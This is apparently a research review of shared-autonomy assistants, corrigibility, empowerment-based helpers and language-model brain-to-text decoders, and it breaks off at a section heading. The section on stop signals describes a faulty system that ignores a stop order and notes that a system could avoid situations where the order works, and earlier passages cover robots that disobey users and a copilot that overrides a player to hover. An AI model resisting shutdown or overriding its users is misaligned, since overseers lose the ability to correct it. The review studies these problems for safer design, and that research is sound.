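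But if the assistant can tell the user which code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. A request for approval is therefore much more useful if it describes the plan than if it only offers "yes" or "no". However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, but not all of it, can make the best strategy defer less.

### When the system's confidence is misplaced

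These calculations assume the copilot's probabilities are right. Suppose it gives the plan a 90% chance of being good, but the correct figure is 60% because the camera missed an object. Acting appears to gain 7 on average but actually loses 2. Deferring to the user who errs 20% of the time would have gained 3.2.

Overriding this user therefore gains 0.2 when the copilot's confidence is justified and loses 5.2 when it is misplaced in this way. If such mistakes affect more than about 4% of these plans, the copilot should defer.

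*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) comp
ares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the user's preferences from the orders and acts on them. If the second robot's model is correct and the user makes mistakes, it can always do better overall, but only by sometimes disobeying.

In simulations, robots whose models omitted some of the features that mattered to the user disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. This suggests that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

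How the robot infers preferences also matters. A robot that used no prior and chose the preferences that best explained the orders took the same actions even if its value of beta was wrong. A wrong beta did change the actions of the theoretically best Bayesian robot, because beta affects how that robot weighs the orders against its prior.

Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the trial period improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The check would fail if the orders happened to fit a wrong model, as in the earlier example with the missing fourth cup.

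A strong prior can leave the user with no way to correct the robot, even if every signal is clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a tower of two blocks to which the user adds one block and the robot adds the last. Of the two shapes the user might want, the first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the user wants the first shape, but the robot starts with an 80% probability on the second. A block at the side fits both shapes, so it raises the probability of the first only from 20% to 33%, and the robot puts the last block on top. If the user puts a block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side. Either way, the robot completes the wrong shape. This happens whenever its prior on the wrong shape is above two thirds.

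The researchers solve this by having the robot assume that the user chooses actions to make the goal clear. Starting on top would rule out the first shape, so a user who wanted the second could start there, and the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first. The user can then get either shape, whatever the robot's prior. The proof covers tasks in which every goal has its own distinguishing action that takes the user no extra effort, and the researchers tested the method only in calculations. A real user who wanted the second shape might start at the side without thinking about it, and the robot would then build the wrong one.

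### AssistanceZero

Assistance games take so much computation to solve that earlier experiments mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. They both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

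An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its guesses early in training were mostly wrong. Even the best version built only 7% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated inferring the goal from deciding what to do. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one. With the same simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house.

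The assistant's quality depended heavily on the simulated players used to train it. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and tried eight models of how people play. The models that assumed optimal or nearly optimal play, including one based on the exponential behaviour model, produced the worst assistants. One of these models finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of the recorded players.

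Sixteen people tested AssistanceZero by each building the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
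| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also liked how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others too. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the recordings included only about nine sessions with a human helper.

The study shows that an assistant can be useful while still very uncertain about the goal. But the players used a keyboard and mouse, which give much clearer signals than EEG, and they could remove a wrong block with one action. The study did not test whether the assistant would give way when mistakes were hard to undo or the player's signals were unreliable.

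### Stop signals, delays and undo

Designers can also protect the user's veto with rules that apply whatever the system believes, such as a reserved stop signal that the copilot always obeys. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) supports this with an example in which a programming error gives 10% of systems the wrong reward function. A faulty system ignores an order to stop because it mistakenly calculates that continuing is better whatever the user wants. The losses are so large that no strategy lets the user gain on average. If the designers hard-code the system to obey the stop order, the user can get an average value of 0.9.

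Carey argues that it is easier to verify one small piece of code than a system's entire model of what people want. But a stop order fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the order works. Rewarding the system for stopping doesn't reliably solve this, since a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. For a robot arm, the safest arrangement is probably a separate stop circuit that the copilot can't control.

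A stop signal takes up one of the user's few commands. If the user has four error-free commands, reserving one for stopping cuts the information in each remaining choice by about a fifth. The system may also stop when the user doesn't want it to. If a decoder checks for the signal every two seconds and wrongly detects it 2% of the time, a task of six and a half minutes will have about four unwanted stops. A signal from another source, such as a muscle the user can still control, might avoid both problems. Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be for a wheelchair in the middle of a road.

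The system can also wait before any step that can't be reversed. The wait has to be long enough for the particular user to respond. In the exoskeleton study described earlier, three seconds might have suited people using eye movements but been too short for those using the slower EEG signals. Waiting five seconds before each of eight steps adds 40 seconds to a task, so it makes sense to wait only where mistakes are permanent.

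A system that acts after a delay also treats silence as consent, although the user may be tired or unable to produce the signal. Requiring explicit approval avoids this, but then a missed signal blocks a plan the user wanted.

Undo makes mistakes less harmful but doesn't prevent them. Suppose the user can always reverse the bad plan in the first example, so that its value is -2 instead of -20. At a probability of 0.6, acting immediately then has an expected value of 5.2, and the copilot no longer needs to ask first. But if the undo signal is wrong 20% of the time and the user gets only one attempt, the expected value of acting first is about 2.3, less than the 3.2 from asking. Undo therefore works best when the user can try again.

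For a coding agent, undo can be as simple as moving files to a backup folder instead of deleting them, which uses some extra storage. A sent email or a spilled drink can't be undone, so actions with such results still need a delay or approval. Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone may not miss a deleted settings file for weeks, so the backup has to last at least that long.

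## Helping without settling on one goal

Some help is useful whatever the user wants. For example, a copilot can stop a robot arm from hitting the table without knowing which cup the user is reaching for. Hindsight optimisation uses this fact but still needs a probability for each goal. Three later methods don't need those probabilities. A diffusion copilot moves the user's command towards what experts do. Interventional assistance replaces a command only if the replacement would be better for every possible goal. Empowerment methods try to increase the user's influence over what happens next. All three still depend on assumptions about which goals people have, so someone with an unusual goal may get little help, or the wrong help.

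### Moving a command towards expert behaviour

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a copilot from a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. They recorded an expert program doing a task with many different goals, then deleted the goals from the recordings. Next, they added random noise to the expert's actions and trained the network to remove it. The network therefore learned which actions the expert takes in each situation, but not which goal each action served.

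When someone uses the copilot, it adds noise to their command and has the network remove it:

noisy command = √(1 − n) × user's command + √n × random noise

Here n is the share of noise, between 0 and 1. With a little noise, the network usually returns an expert action close to the user's command. When n is close to 1, the noise erases almost all of the command, and the network just returns an action that some expert might have taken. The designer controls the amount of noise with the forward diffusion ratio, the fraction of the noising steps that the copilot applies. The researchers used 50 steps, so a ratio of 0.4 means 20 steps of adding noise and 20 of removing it.

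Suppose experts in some situation always move at full speed, half the time to the left and half to the right, and the user commands a move to the left at 40% of full speed. A perfectly trained network would always return a full-speed movement. That movement would be to the left 96% of the time with n at 0.05, 77% at 0.2, and 54% at 0.8. More noise therefore gives the copilot more freedom to correct a bad command, but also makes it more likely to choose the wrong goal.

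Yoneda and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with one goal on the left and one on the right. A simulated user who wanted the left goal reached it in two of ten attempts without help and in most attempts with the copilot at moderate ratios. As the ratio approached 1, the copilot went to each goal about half the time.

They also tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. With a ratio of 0.4, a simulated player who often chose random actions landed successfully 68% of the time, compared with 21% without the copilot. But a player whose command was always zero also succeeded 27% of the time with the copilot, so some of the benefit came from the copilot flying well and landing in the right place by chance.

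Seventeen people raised their success rate in the same game from 2% to 32%, although they still crashed 61% of the time. In a test with a real robot arm, 14 people had to place a disk on one of two posts. Their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they needed about a third fewer steps.

The method assumes that the demonstrations include what the user wants. If the experts always put cups down upright, the copilot will tend to resist someone who wants to turn a cup over to dry. The copilot also gives the same amount of help throughout a task, even when the user is doing well. In a simulated block-pushing task, a ratio of 0.2 lowered an expert's success rate from 99% to 95%.

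Training the copilot doesn't require a model of the user. This is an advantage because many learned copilots practise with a simulated user, and may then work badly with people who behave differently. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) calls the choice of simulated user a central design challenge, and uses one that stays close to recorded data. Diffusion is slow, though, because it removes noise in many steps. According to *SAPS* (2026), a newer system called Flash-Back uses consistency models, which need fewer steps, to run fast enough for real-time control.

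### Replacing a command that is worse for every goal

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, kept the diffusion copilot but changed when it acts. Their method, interventional assistance, compares the copilot's action with the user's command for each possible goal:

A = (1/N) × Σ sign[Q(copilot's action, g) − Q(user's command, g)]

The sum runs over all N goals, and Q is again the expected future reward. The sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The copilot steps in only if A equals 1, which means its action is better for every goal. Otherwise, the system carries out the user's command unchanged.

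Suppose there are three cups, and the table gives Q for each action.

| Situation | Action | Cup A | Cup B | Cup C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's command would drive the gripper into the table | User's | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | Copilot's | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| The user pushes towards cup C | User's | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| | Copilot's | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the first situation, the copilot's action is better for all three cups, so A is 1 and the copilot steps in. In the second, A is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or one third, and the user keeps control. A copilot that averaged over equally likely cups would have chosen its own action, which averages 6.3, compared with 5 for the user's.

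An unlikely goal therefore counts as much as a likely one. In the earlier example of three mistaken pushes, the copilot gave cup C a probability of only 1% and steered away from it. Under interventional assistance, the user could have gone straight to C. But if the user wanted A and the decoder wrongly output a push towards C, the system would carry out that push too.

### Eight people landing a spacecraft

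McMahan and colleagues tested the method with eight people who had never played Lunar Lander. Each played 90 rounds alone, 90 with a diffusion copilot that acted constantly, and 90 with interventional assistance, without being told which was on.

| | Alone | Constant copilot | Interventional assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
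| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed in the wrong place | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The constant copilot was best at preventing crashes, but in more than a quarter of rounds it kept the player in the air until time ran out or landed in the wrong place. Crashes were more than twice as common with interventional assistance, but almost all the rounds without a crash ended between the flags. Participants felt that interventional assistance gave them about as much influence over the spacecraft as playing alone, and significantly more than the constant copilot did.

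The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the constant copilot, because McMahan and colleagues set its ratio to 0.2, whereas Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for their simulated players in this game. A better setting might have reduced the gap. The improvement over playing alone is too large for this to matter, but results from eight people using game controllers are weak evidence about users with noisy brain signals.

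### Why the copilot rarely steps in

Lunar Lander suits this method because a crash is bad wherever the player wants to land. The copilot intervened mostly at the start, when a random force disturbed the spacecraft, and near touchdown. In many other tasks, few actions are bad for every goal. If there are cups all around the gripper, almost any push brings it closer to one of them. Adding goals makes intervention even rarer, because the copilot allows any action that is acceptable for at least one goal.

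In Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch targets, the copilot could prevent some harmful movements but could not guide the arm to a particular target. A simulated user with random errors hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with interventional assistance, while an expert hit 18.8. Another simulated user, who often repeated the previous action, improved only from 8.5 to 8.7. With the constant copilot, none of these users, including the expert, hit any targets.

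Interventional assistance also needs a list of possible goals. When the researchers replaced the list for Reacher with assumed goals near the arm's current position, the user with random errors still hit 2.9 targets a minute. They suggest that future versions could ignore unlikely goals or give them less weight. The copilot could then help more often, but a user who had one of those goals would lose some protection.

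### The expert Q and the guarantee

Someone also has to supply the values of Q. McMahan and colleagues trained an expert program that could see the goal, using up to three million steps in simulation. They found that Q was unreliable in unfamiliar situations unless training started from many different positions. A home robot would need a good simulator of the home or many expert demonstrations.

Even with an accurate Q, the copilot can step in too late, because Q measures how well things would go if an expert took over after the current action. An expert might easily recover from a fast descent that a beginner would turn into a crash, so the copilot could judge the beginner's command acceptable.

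The paper proves that if the user is nearly optimal, the combined system does at least as well as the user alone, because the copilot can't find an action much better for the user's true goal than the user's own. The proof assumes that the true goal is on the list and that Q is accurate. If the camera misses a cup, for example, the copilot might replace a good push towards it.

The other part of the guarantee is that if the user's actions are close to the worst possible, the system does at least as well as the copilot alone. The proof assumes that the copilot would almost always intervene for such a user. But an action can be terrible for the user's goal and excellent for another. In the second situation in the table, pushing towards C might be the worst action for someone who wants A, yet the copilot would not intervene. The proof also assumes that whenever the copilot doesn't intervene,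 the user's action is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal, which is false in the same example. This part therefore needs the stronger assumption that the user's actions are bad for every goal on the list.

Most users are between these extremes. For them, the paper proves only a limit on how much the copilot can lower their score, and that limit grows with how often the copilot steps in and how much it changes. With a common discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step's reward count 1% less than the previous step's, the limit exceeds the gap between the best and worst possible scores once the copilot changes more than about 1% of the user's actions. The theorem then rules nothing out, so the experiments are much better evidence for ordinary users.

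### Increasing the user's influence

A robot could also help someone by clearing a path, without knowing where they want to go. Empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, turns this idea into a number:

empowerment = max I(actions; resulting state)

I is mutual information, here the number of bits of information that a person's actions provide about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four places has 2 bits of empowerment, which rises to 3 bits if a robot unblocks a doorway that leads to four more.

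*AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains an assistant by adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. In one example, a robot controls four doors. Opening two of them gives the person access to new places. Opening the other two doesn't, because one is too small for the person and the other leads somewhere they can already go.

The researchers compared AvE with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who was trying to reach a goal square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. These are the results when the person started in the centre, with the number of steps averaged over successful trials:

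| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Infers the goal from a short list that omits the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that inferred goals was faster when it had a short, correct list of possible goals. Without one, it sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block and gave no further evidence, so the assistant never corrected its mistake. The assistant that maximised empowerment was slower but always succeeded.

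Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for most real tasks. For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained this way, compared with 17% with an otherwise similar copilot. Both copilots were also rewarded during training for landing in the right place, although they weren't given its location. The study thus tested empowerment only as an addition to an ordinary reward.

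The new copilot mostly helped by keeping the spacecraft slow and stable. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a spacecraft can no longer go to other places once it has landed. The same problem could affect any task in which reaching the goal means giving up other options.

### Effective empowerment

The standard definition of empowerment counts everything a person could do, including things they would never want to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposed "effective empowerment", which uses the person's actual behaviour instead. It measures how many bits the person's current action reveals about a later state, and adds this up over time, with less weight on the distant future. Suppose someone is equally likely to push left or right, and each push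 sends the robot to a different room. Their action then has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. If the robot goes to the same room either way, the effective empowerment is zero.

The assistant learns to estimate this quantity with neural networks. One network predicts future states using the person's action, and another predicts them without it. The assistant gets a higher reward when knowing the action makes the actual future easier to predict.

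Myers and colleagues proved that, over a sufficiently long horizon, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a person's average reward, which measures how well they achieve their goals. The proof assumes that people follow the exponential behaviour model, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is unrealistic because people care far more about some outcomes than others. The result is also an average over many possible goals, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular person will benefit.

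In simulations, the new method handled harder tasks than AvE. In one kitchen layout of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it scored 91, compared with 5 for AvE and 69 for an assistant that acted randomly. In another layout, the new method scored 8.4, AvE 5.7 and the random assistant 6.0. The assistants' partners were programs trained to imitate people, and the researchers did not test the method with real users.

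They also acknowledge that maximising empowerment can conflict with what people want. Their example is a family that has fewer options for holidays after deciding to have a child, a decision an assistant should not try to prevent.

Because effective empowerment is calculated from actual behaviour, it can also undervalue a firm decision. If someone always pushes left in a given situation, the push is completely predictable, so its effective empowerment is zero even if it takes them where they want to go. An assistant could therefore score better by leading people to situations where they hesitate between different outcomes, though it is unclear whether this would be a problem in practice.

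### Stopping before the text becomes hard to predict

The low value of predictable actions can be useful for a coding assistant, because programmers would often rather not type the predictable parts. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Empower. The assistant writes the obvious next piece of code, then stops so the programmer can make the next real choice. It doesn't interrupt with clarifying questions.

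To train it, the researchers take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each following token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The method keeps the longest continuation that satisfies this rule:

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < threshold

The researchers train the assistant to produce this exact continuation. They assume the programmer would have accepted the original text, so they don't need ratings from users.

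Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. With a threshold of 1 bit, the suggestion can continue as long as its combined probability is above 50%.

| Token | Its probability | Probability of the suggestion so far | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.70 |

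The total is below 1 bit after three tokens but not after four, so the suggestion stops after three. It would eventually stop even if every token were easy to predict. If each token had a probability of 0.95, the suggestion could include 13.

If a programmer's next token is easy to predict, it has low effective empowerment because it can't reveal much about the rest of the program. But a token that is hard to predict may also have low effective empowerment. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may sometimes stop unnecessarily.

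### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with language models playing the programmer. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems. With the best alternative, an assistant trained to suggest the next 20 tokens, they solved 7.0%. The training programs came from the same model that played the programmer, so the assistant had been trained to predict this particular user.

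The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but that figure seems to describe the best case. In the tables, Empower beat the 20-token baseline in all six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer, with gains ranging from 31% to 191% and averaging about 107%.

The simulations also showed that acceptance rate is a poor measure of help. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% from Empower. Yet the programmer solved 16% of the problems with the untrained assistant and 28% with Empower.

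In the study with real people, 18 participants worked on a Python problem alone, then with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. The Empower assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333.

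By these figures, participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower, compared with 21 from the other assistant. They also deleted less of the text they accepted, 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9. The results suggest that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and needs less correction, but they don't show that participants finished sooner. Only one of the assistants had extra training, so the study also can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of training.

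The threshold in this study was much looser than in the worked example. After a small pilot study, the researchers set it to 4 bits, which lets a suggestion continue until its total probability falls to about 6%. That would easily have allowed all four tokens in the example. In the simulations, they used 0.32 bits, which corresponds to a total probability of about 80%.

### When predictable text is wrong

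Text that is easy to predict for most people can still be wrong for someone with an unusual goal. The language model's estimate is an average over everything people might be trying to do:

P(text) = Σ P(text | g) · P(g)

Suppose 90% of programmers who have written the same code so far want the usual thing, and would continue with a certain line 95% of the time. The other 10% want something else and would never write it. The line has a probability of about 86%, or 0.23 bits, which is well under a threshold of 1 bit, so the assistant suggests it to everyone, including the 10% for whom it is always wrong. Empower does not specify a goal, but it still favours common ones. Interventional assistance would not suggest the line, because being worse for even one goal is enough to rule it out.

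One of the problems in the human study shows how this could happen. Participants had to simulate a player walking across a grid of lava whose rows and columns were numbered from 1. Python counts from 0, so an obvious line to look up the player's square would read the wrong square unless the program had already subtracted 1. The model that estimated probabilities during training saw only the code, not the problem description, so its estimates couldn't account for such requirements.

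The assistant can adapt as the user writes more. If the programmer in the 10% group writes a line that is five times as likely under the unusual goal, the probability of that goal rises to 36%. The wrong suggestion still has a probability of 61% and passes the threshold. After a second such line, the probability of the wrong suggestion falls to 25%, and the assistant stops before making it. With the 4-bit threshold from the human study, the assistant would need four such lines before it stopped.

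This is often a small problem for code suggestions, because the programmer can ignore or delete a wrong line. The danger is greater if the programmer accepts a plausible line without noticing the mistake. Ellis and colleagues also suggest that future assistants could predict when a person would take an action and then take it automatically. Someone with an unusual goal would then have to undo a wrong action instead of declining it beforehand, and some actions can't be undone.

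## Typing by brain signal with a language model

Language models make typing by brain signal much more accurate, but they can also replace an unusual sentence with a common one. Unlike a programmer, who can type over a wrong suggestion, the user may have no reliable way to correct the error, because the correction may have to go through the same noisy signal.

### Weighing the signal against the language model

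A text decoder combines two estimates. A signal model estimates how probable the recorded brain activity would be if the user meant a given text. A language model estimates how probable that text is in the first place, based on large amounts of other people's writing. The decoder scores each candidate and outputs the one with the highest score:

score(text) = log P(signal | text) + w · log P(text)

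At w = 1, this is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the language model as the prior. A lower w weakens the prior, and w = 0 removes it.

Suppose a man wants to write "tell the goat I said hello", and the decoder's only other candidate is "tell the guests I said hello". The brain signal favours "goat" by 20 to 1, but the language model favours "guests" by 1,000 to 1. Giving the language model a weight of w raises its odds to the power w.

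| w | Language model's odds for "guests" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | "Goat" with 95% |
| 0.3 | 8 to 1 | "Goat" with 72% |
| 0.43 | 20 to 1 | About even |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | "Guests" with 98% |

Lowering w can reduce average accuracy. Suppose people mean "guests" 1,000 times for every time they mean "goat", and the signal favours the right sentence 20 times out of 21. At w = 0.3, the decoder follows the signal and gets 4.8% of these sentences wrong. At w = 1, it always writes "guests" and gets 0.1% wrong, so a designer who looks only at average accuracy would choose w = 1. But all of the errors at that setting fall on the goat sentence, so no single attempt by the man to write it can succeed.

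He could repeat the sentence and have the decoder add up the evidence. If the errors are independent, two attempts that each favour "goat" by 20 to 1 combine to 400 to 1, which still isn't enough for the decoder to choose "goat" at w = 1. A third such attempt raises the ratio to 8,000 to 1, and the decoder then chooses "goat" with a probability of 89%.

A lower w is also the right choice if the language model misjudges the user. For example, a user who keeps a goat might mention it once for every ten mentions of guests. Setting w to one third turns the general odds of 1,000 to 1 into this user's odds of 10 to 1. For someone whose writing is more typical, the same setting would make the decoder rely too much on the signal, as an overestimated beta does.

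At w = 1, the decoder writes "guests" with a probability of 99.9% even if the signal contains no information. The sentence reads well, so a reader can't tell that the brain activity contributed nothing to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, call this "signal neglect" and describe it as a basic problem of current programs that turn EEG into text. They add that BLEU, a common measure of quality, can hide the problem. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the output shares with the correct text, so frequent words such as "the" and "of" can raise the score of a sentence with the wrong meaning.

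### Brain2Qwerty

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes typing from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version, which needed the exact time of every keystroke. It combined a neural network with a small language model that estimated how likely sequences of up to nine characters were.

For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine healthy volunteers for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). The volunteers heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text on the screen, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The new version doesn't need the keystroke times.

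*Text Without Typing* describes a system that works in three stages. First, an encoder turns brain activity into characters. A second network then groups the characters into words and represents each word in a form that the language model can use. Finally, a version of the language model Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on this task uses the characters and word representations to write a corrected sentence.

The Decoder compares the result with the raw output of the encoder, and with the encoder plus the older kind of language model:

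| | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with the older language model | 43% | 26% |
| Full second version | 39% | 31% |

Most of the reduction in word errors therefore came with the simpler language model, which also reduced character errors. The large language model cut word errors by another four percentage points but raised character errors by five. It has learned to write fluent sentences and does so even when the brain signal gives little support for them. For the participant with the worst results, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs".

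### Why the two measures diverge

A word with one wrong letter counts as one wrong word, but as only one wrong character. Suppose the encoder outputs two versions of the sentence about cars, which has seven words and 33 characters including spaces. In the first version, two words have one wrong letter each, and in the second, six words do. The language model corrects the first version completely, but turns the second into the sentence about the stairs.

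| | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, encoder alone | 2 of 7 | 2 of 33 |
| First attempt, with the language model | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 |
| Second attempt, encoder alone | 6 of 7 | 6 of 33 |
| Second attempt, with the language model | 6 of 7 | 18 of 33 |

Over both attempts, the word error rate falls from 57% to 43%, while the character error rate rises from 12% to 27%. Nearly every word in the second attempt was already wrong, so replacing it with an unrelated sentence adds character errors but no word errors.

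The Decoder reports that Zhang and colleagues consider words and meaning more relevant than characters because communication depends on meaning. This is reasonable for averages, but a reader who sees "cars ate nit alliwed om thus rosd" knows that something went wrong and can probably work out the sentence. The sentence about the stairs shows no sign of an error, so someone might act on it.

### How close this is to a usable device

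Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the system's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% seems to come from an earlier study that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and is much slower than MEG. The language model from the system's first version already reached 57% on the same new recordings, which is a more informative comparison.

The accounts also differ on details. The Decoder reports that 47% of the best participant's sentences had at most one wrong word. Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives the figure as half, and Meta's post as "more than half". Meta also describes the system as capable of decoding in real time, whereas The Decoder lists real-time decoding among the features still missing.

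More training data would probably help. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder got about half of the characters wrong after training on 20 hours of recordings and about a quarter wrong after 90 hours, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Switching to EEG would greatly increase errors, since The Decoder reports that the first version had a character error rate of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG.

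The bigger uncertainty is whether these results carry over to people who can't type. The useful signal comes mainly from the part of the brain that controls finger movements, and the volunteers actually moved their fingers. Implants can pick up such signals in people with paralysis. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant with a spinal cord injury who typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6% of words wrong. Nobody has yet shown this with comparable accuracy using sensors outside the skull. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) warns against mistaking non-invasive demonstrations for systems ready for use with an unrestricted vocabulary.

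### Choosing phrases with the P300 response

ChatBCI-Assist, from Rutgers University, uses ordinary EEG and needs much less information from the signal. The user looks at a grid of letters, words and whole phrases while the system quickly lights up one row or column after another. When a flash includes the item the user is attending to, the brain produces an electrical response called the P300 about 300 milliseconds later. The system identifies which row and column triggered this response and selects the item where they cross. Twelve flashes cover all 36 items in a six-by-six grid.

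A single brain response is hard to pick out of the noise, so these systems repeat the flashes. ChatBCI-Assist ends a selection when it has enough evidence instead of using a fixed number of flashes, according to the Polish technology site CHIP.pl.

The suggestions come from a language model that the researchers adapted with sample messages about the everyday needs of people with ALS. The model runs on the user's computer, so private messages don't have to go over the internet. Its predecessor, *ChatBCI* (2024), sent queries to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave seven participants the suggested words as extra keys.

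Ten healthy people tested the new system. When they had to copy a sentence exactly, they wrote 19.7 characters a minute on average, nearly twice as fast as with ordinary dictionary suggestions. When they only had to preserve the meaning, they reached 30.7 characters a minute, nearly three times as fast as with dictionary suggestions. At five characters a word, these speeds are about four and six words a minute.

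CHIP.pl points out that this doesn't mean the system reads the brain three times as fast. Suppose each selection takes ten seconds. Spelling "I want water" takes 12 selections, or two minutes, which is six characters a minute. If the user instead picks the suggested phrase "Give me water", 13 characters appear after ten seconds, which is 78 a minute. The decoder made six selections a minute in both cases. A wordier suggestion with the same meaning would look faster still, so characters per minute is a poor measure once exact wording no longer matters, and time per message would be better.

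The user still benefits because the message arrives sooner and takes less effort. Participants found the system less tiring than the older one and rated the meaning-based mode easier to use. Laleh Najafizadeh, who led the research, told Shore News Network that such systems should predict what people intend to communicate rather than try to reproduce every word.

That works well when the goal is a glass of water. But "Give me water" sounds more like an order than "I want water", and such differences matter more in an apology, a joke or an argument with a doctor, where the wording is part of what the person wants to achieve. The ratings come from healthy volunteers who could go back to speaking in their own words after the experiment, so they don't show how much users would mind the system's wording. Someone who depended on the system would use its phrases with their family every day. The Rutgers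 team is planning trials with people who have ALS.

Suggestions also save the least effort on the messages that are hardest to predict. *Effect of Large Language Models on P300 Speller Performance with Cross-Subject Training* tested this in simulations, using passages with rare words and words missing from the system's vocabulary. Language models that predict one character at a time made typing about 10% faster. The Rutgers gains were far larger, but the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

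### Two years of home use with an implant

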